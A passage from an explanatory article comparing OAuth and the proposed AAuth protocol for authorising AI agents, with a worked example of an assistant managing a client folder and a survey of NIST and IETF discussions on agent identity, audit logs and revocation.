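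However, a new protocol wouldn't make the assistant predictable. *AI Identity* points out that every current mechanism authenticates a container, such as a token or a running program, and none can establish what the model will do next. Any replacement based on credentials would have the same limitation as OAuth. The premises give good reasons to record the task and check individual actions, but a firm can do both while keeping OAuth.

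### AAuth, a different protocol

Hardt wrote the OAuth 2.0 standard and now proposes AAuth. At an IETF meeting in June 2026, Hardt said OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need, but advised people to keep using it where it does what they want.

In AAuth, every running copy of an agent has its own identifier and signing key, and it signs each request, so there are no bearer tokens. An agent provider issues the agent's identity. A person server, chosen by the user or her organisation, represents her to other services and handles her approvals. An approved task is called a mission. For Maria's folder, one version of the procedure would go like this:

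1. The assistant creates a key, and its agent provider issues a token that ties the key to the assistant's identifier.
2. The assistant proposes a mission, such as "tidy the Alder folder", and Maria approves it through her person server.
3. The person server issues a person token, which tells the file server whom the assistant acts for but grants no access.
4. The assistant presents this token to the file server, which replies with a signed description of the access needed.
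5. The assistant forwards the description to the person server, which compares the request with the mission and the log so far. Maria can question the assistant before she decides.
6. The person server issues an authorisation token, and the assistant uses it at the file server.

In step 5, Maria could ask the assistant whether it intended to delete anything. Its answer might be wrong, but both the question and the answer would be in the log.

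| | OAuth with MCP's rules | AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The client ID identifies an application, and an optional actor claim can name the agent | Each running copy has an identifier, but many services never receive it |
| Records | No requirement to record tool calls | A mission log at the person server, if the task has a mission |
| Revocation | A standard request cancels one token, and exchanged tokens may continue | Rules for who may revoke what, and for passing revocations on |

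As the attribution row shows, in three of AAuth's five ways to get access, including the one above, no token that the service reads contains the agent's identifier. This makes it harder for services to track an agent, but it also means the file server's log would again name only Maria. The firm could still identify the assistant if the server logged a fingerprint of its key, because the person server knows which agent uses that key. AAuth also has no claim for a delegation chain, so a service couldn't read the earlier agents in the chain from the token.

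Signed requests could be more useful as evidence, because the signature proves possession of the key and also covers a hash of the request's contents. If the file server kept the assistant's signed request to move draft-03, the firm could show that a bug in the server had turned the move into a deletion, which it couldn't show with an ordinary bearer token.

The mission log contains everything that passes between the agent and the person server, including requests for access and reports of completed actions. Maria's firm could run the person server itself and set its own retention period, which it can't do when a vendor holds the conversation. But the person server isn't involved in every call, so the log may contain only the assistant's own account of what it deleted. Missions are also optional, and the protocol doesn't enforce the list of tools approved in them.

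AAuth doesn't remove the basic delay in revocation, because its tokens are signed JWTs that a service can check by itself. Its rules for passing on revocations could extend a revocation to related tokens, in cases that OAuth leaves to each deployment, but a job in the storage service's queue would still need a separate check.

Hardt reported three deployments in June, with four more on the way. The draft of 25 September is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on 29 March 2027. Hardt's company, Hellō, runs a login service, so it would be well placed to offer person servers. According to the project's description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, AAuth complements OAuth, which would still handle users' logins in the browser, so even AAuth's supporters don't present it as a complete replacement.

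### Similar features on top of OAuth

Ganesan's design adds many of the same protections to OAuth and MCP. A separate program on Maria's machine would hold the assistant's keys in secure hardware, out of the language model's reach. Maria would use a passkey, which replaces a password at login, to sign a mandate limiting which services the assistant can use, what it can do there and for how long. Deletions could require a fresh signature from her phone.

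Every request that needs a credential goes to the program for signing, so the program can also record each one, including those it refuses. Each signature includes the latest hash of this record, so the services the assistant calls receive the outside copies of the hash that a tamper-evident log needs.

Ganesan and Hardt disagree about adoption. Ganesan expects a design to fail if every service must adopt a new protocol, so Ganesan's design builds on methods services already use. Hardt wants each party to be able to adopt AAuth independently, starting with services that only check an agent's signature. AAuth has working deployments, but Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. Ganesan's program also can't observe actions that need no credential, such as changes to files on Maria's laptop.

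### What NIST asked and heard

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project on agent identity. NIST asked how organisations use agents, what new problems agents cause and which standards and technologies apply. It also asked more detailed questions about identification, authorisation, auditing, prompt injection and non-repudiation, which means preventing someone from credibly denying an action. Comments closed on 2 April.

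The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Aegis Labs (2026) argued that identity systems built for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents. Its response, based on a specification it had written, called for agents to be a third category with their own authorisation model. SpruceID, a digital identity software company, wants permissions to be signed documents that different systems can verify, much like the credentials it builds (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026).

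In a separate NIST consultation on agent security, companies including Okta and Cloudflare asked for unique agent credentials and revocation at machine speed. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found agreement that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents.

NIST's own position is close to Tabata's. Its post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the comments, treats shared credentials, long-lived keys and excessive permissions as old problems that agents make worse. It recommends building on OAuth and other existing standards but accepts that they need to evolve. It describes consumer use as a harder problem, because a service may be unable to tell an agent from the person who gave the agent her password.

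NIST has since published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page invites further feedback at any time ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI). Galluzzo describes a planned project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. A working demonstration could show which of the proposed extensions are necessary, especially if it tested logs and revocation as well as access.

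### The OAuth working group's discussions

The IETF group that maintains OAuth has not chosen between extending it and starting again. At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman distinguished practical additions to existing OAuth systems from an overhaul that could take nearly a decade. One of the chairs suggested discussing AAuth first and deciding later whether it belonged in the group. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026), a draft charter on which comments closed in May, allows for new mechanisms as well as extensions for agents.

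The group returned to the question in a series of online meetings in September, with more planned for October. According to Flanagan, the series is about whether OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold when agents act with less direct human involvement. The meeting on 14 September covered a proposal to tie OAuth tokens to a key through HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that AAuth uses to sign requests. If the group adopted it, OAuth users could have signed requests without moving to a new protocol, but they would still lack AAuth's missions and its identifier for each running agent.

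In an account from early October, Flanagan describes questions that were still open and stresses that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it. Record-keeping may fall outside the group's work. In June, George Fletcher called audit a gap and asked whether to leave it to another group, and the draft charter includes no work on it.
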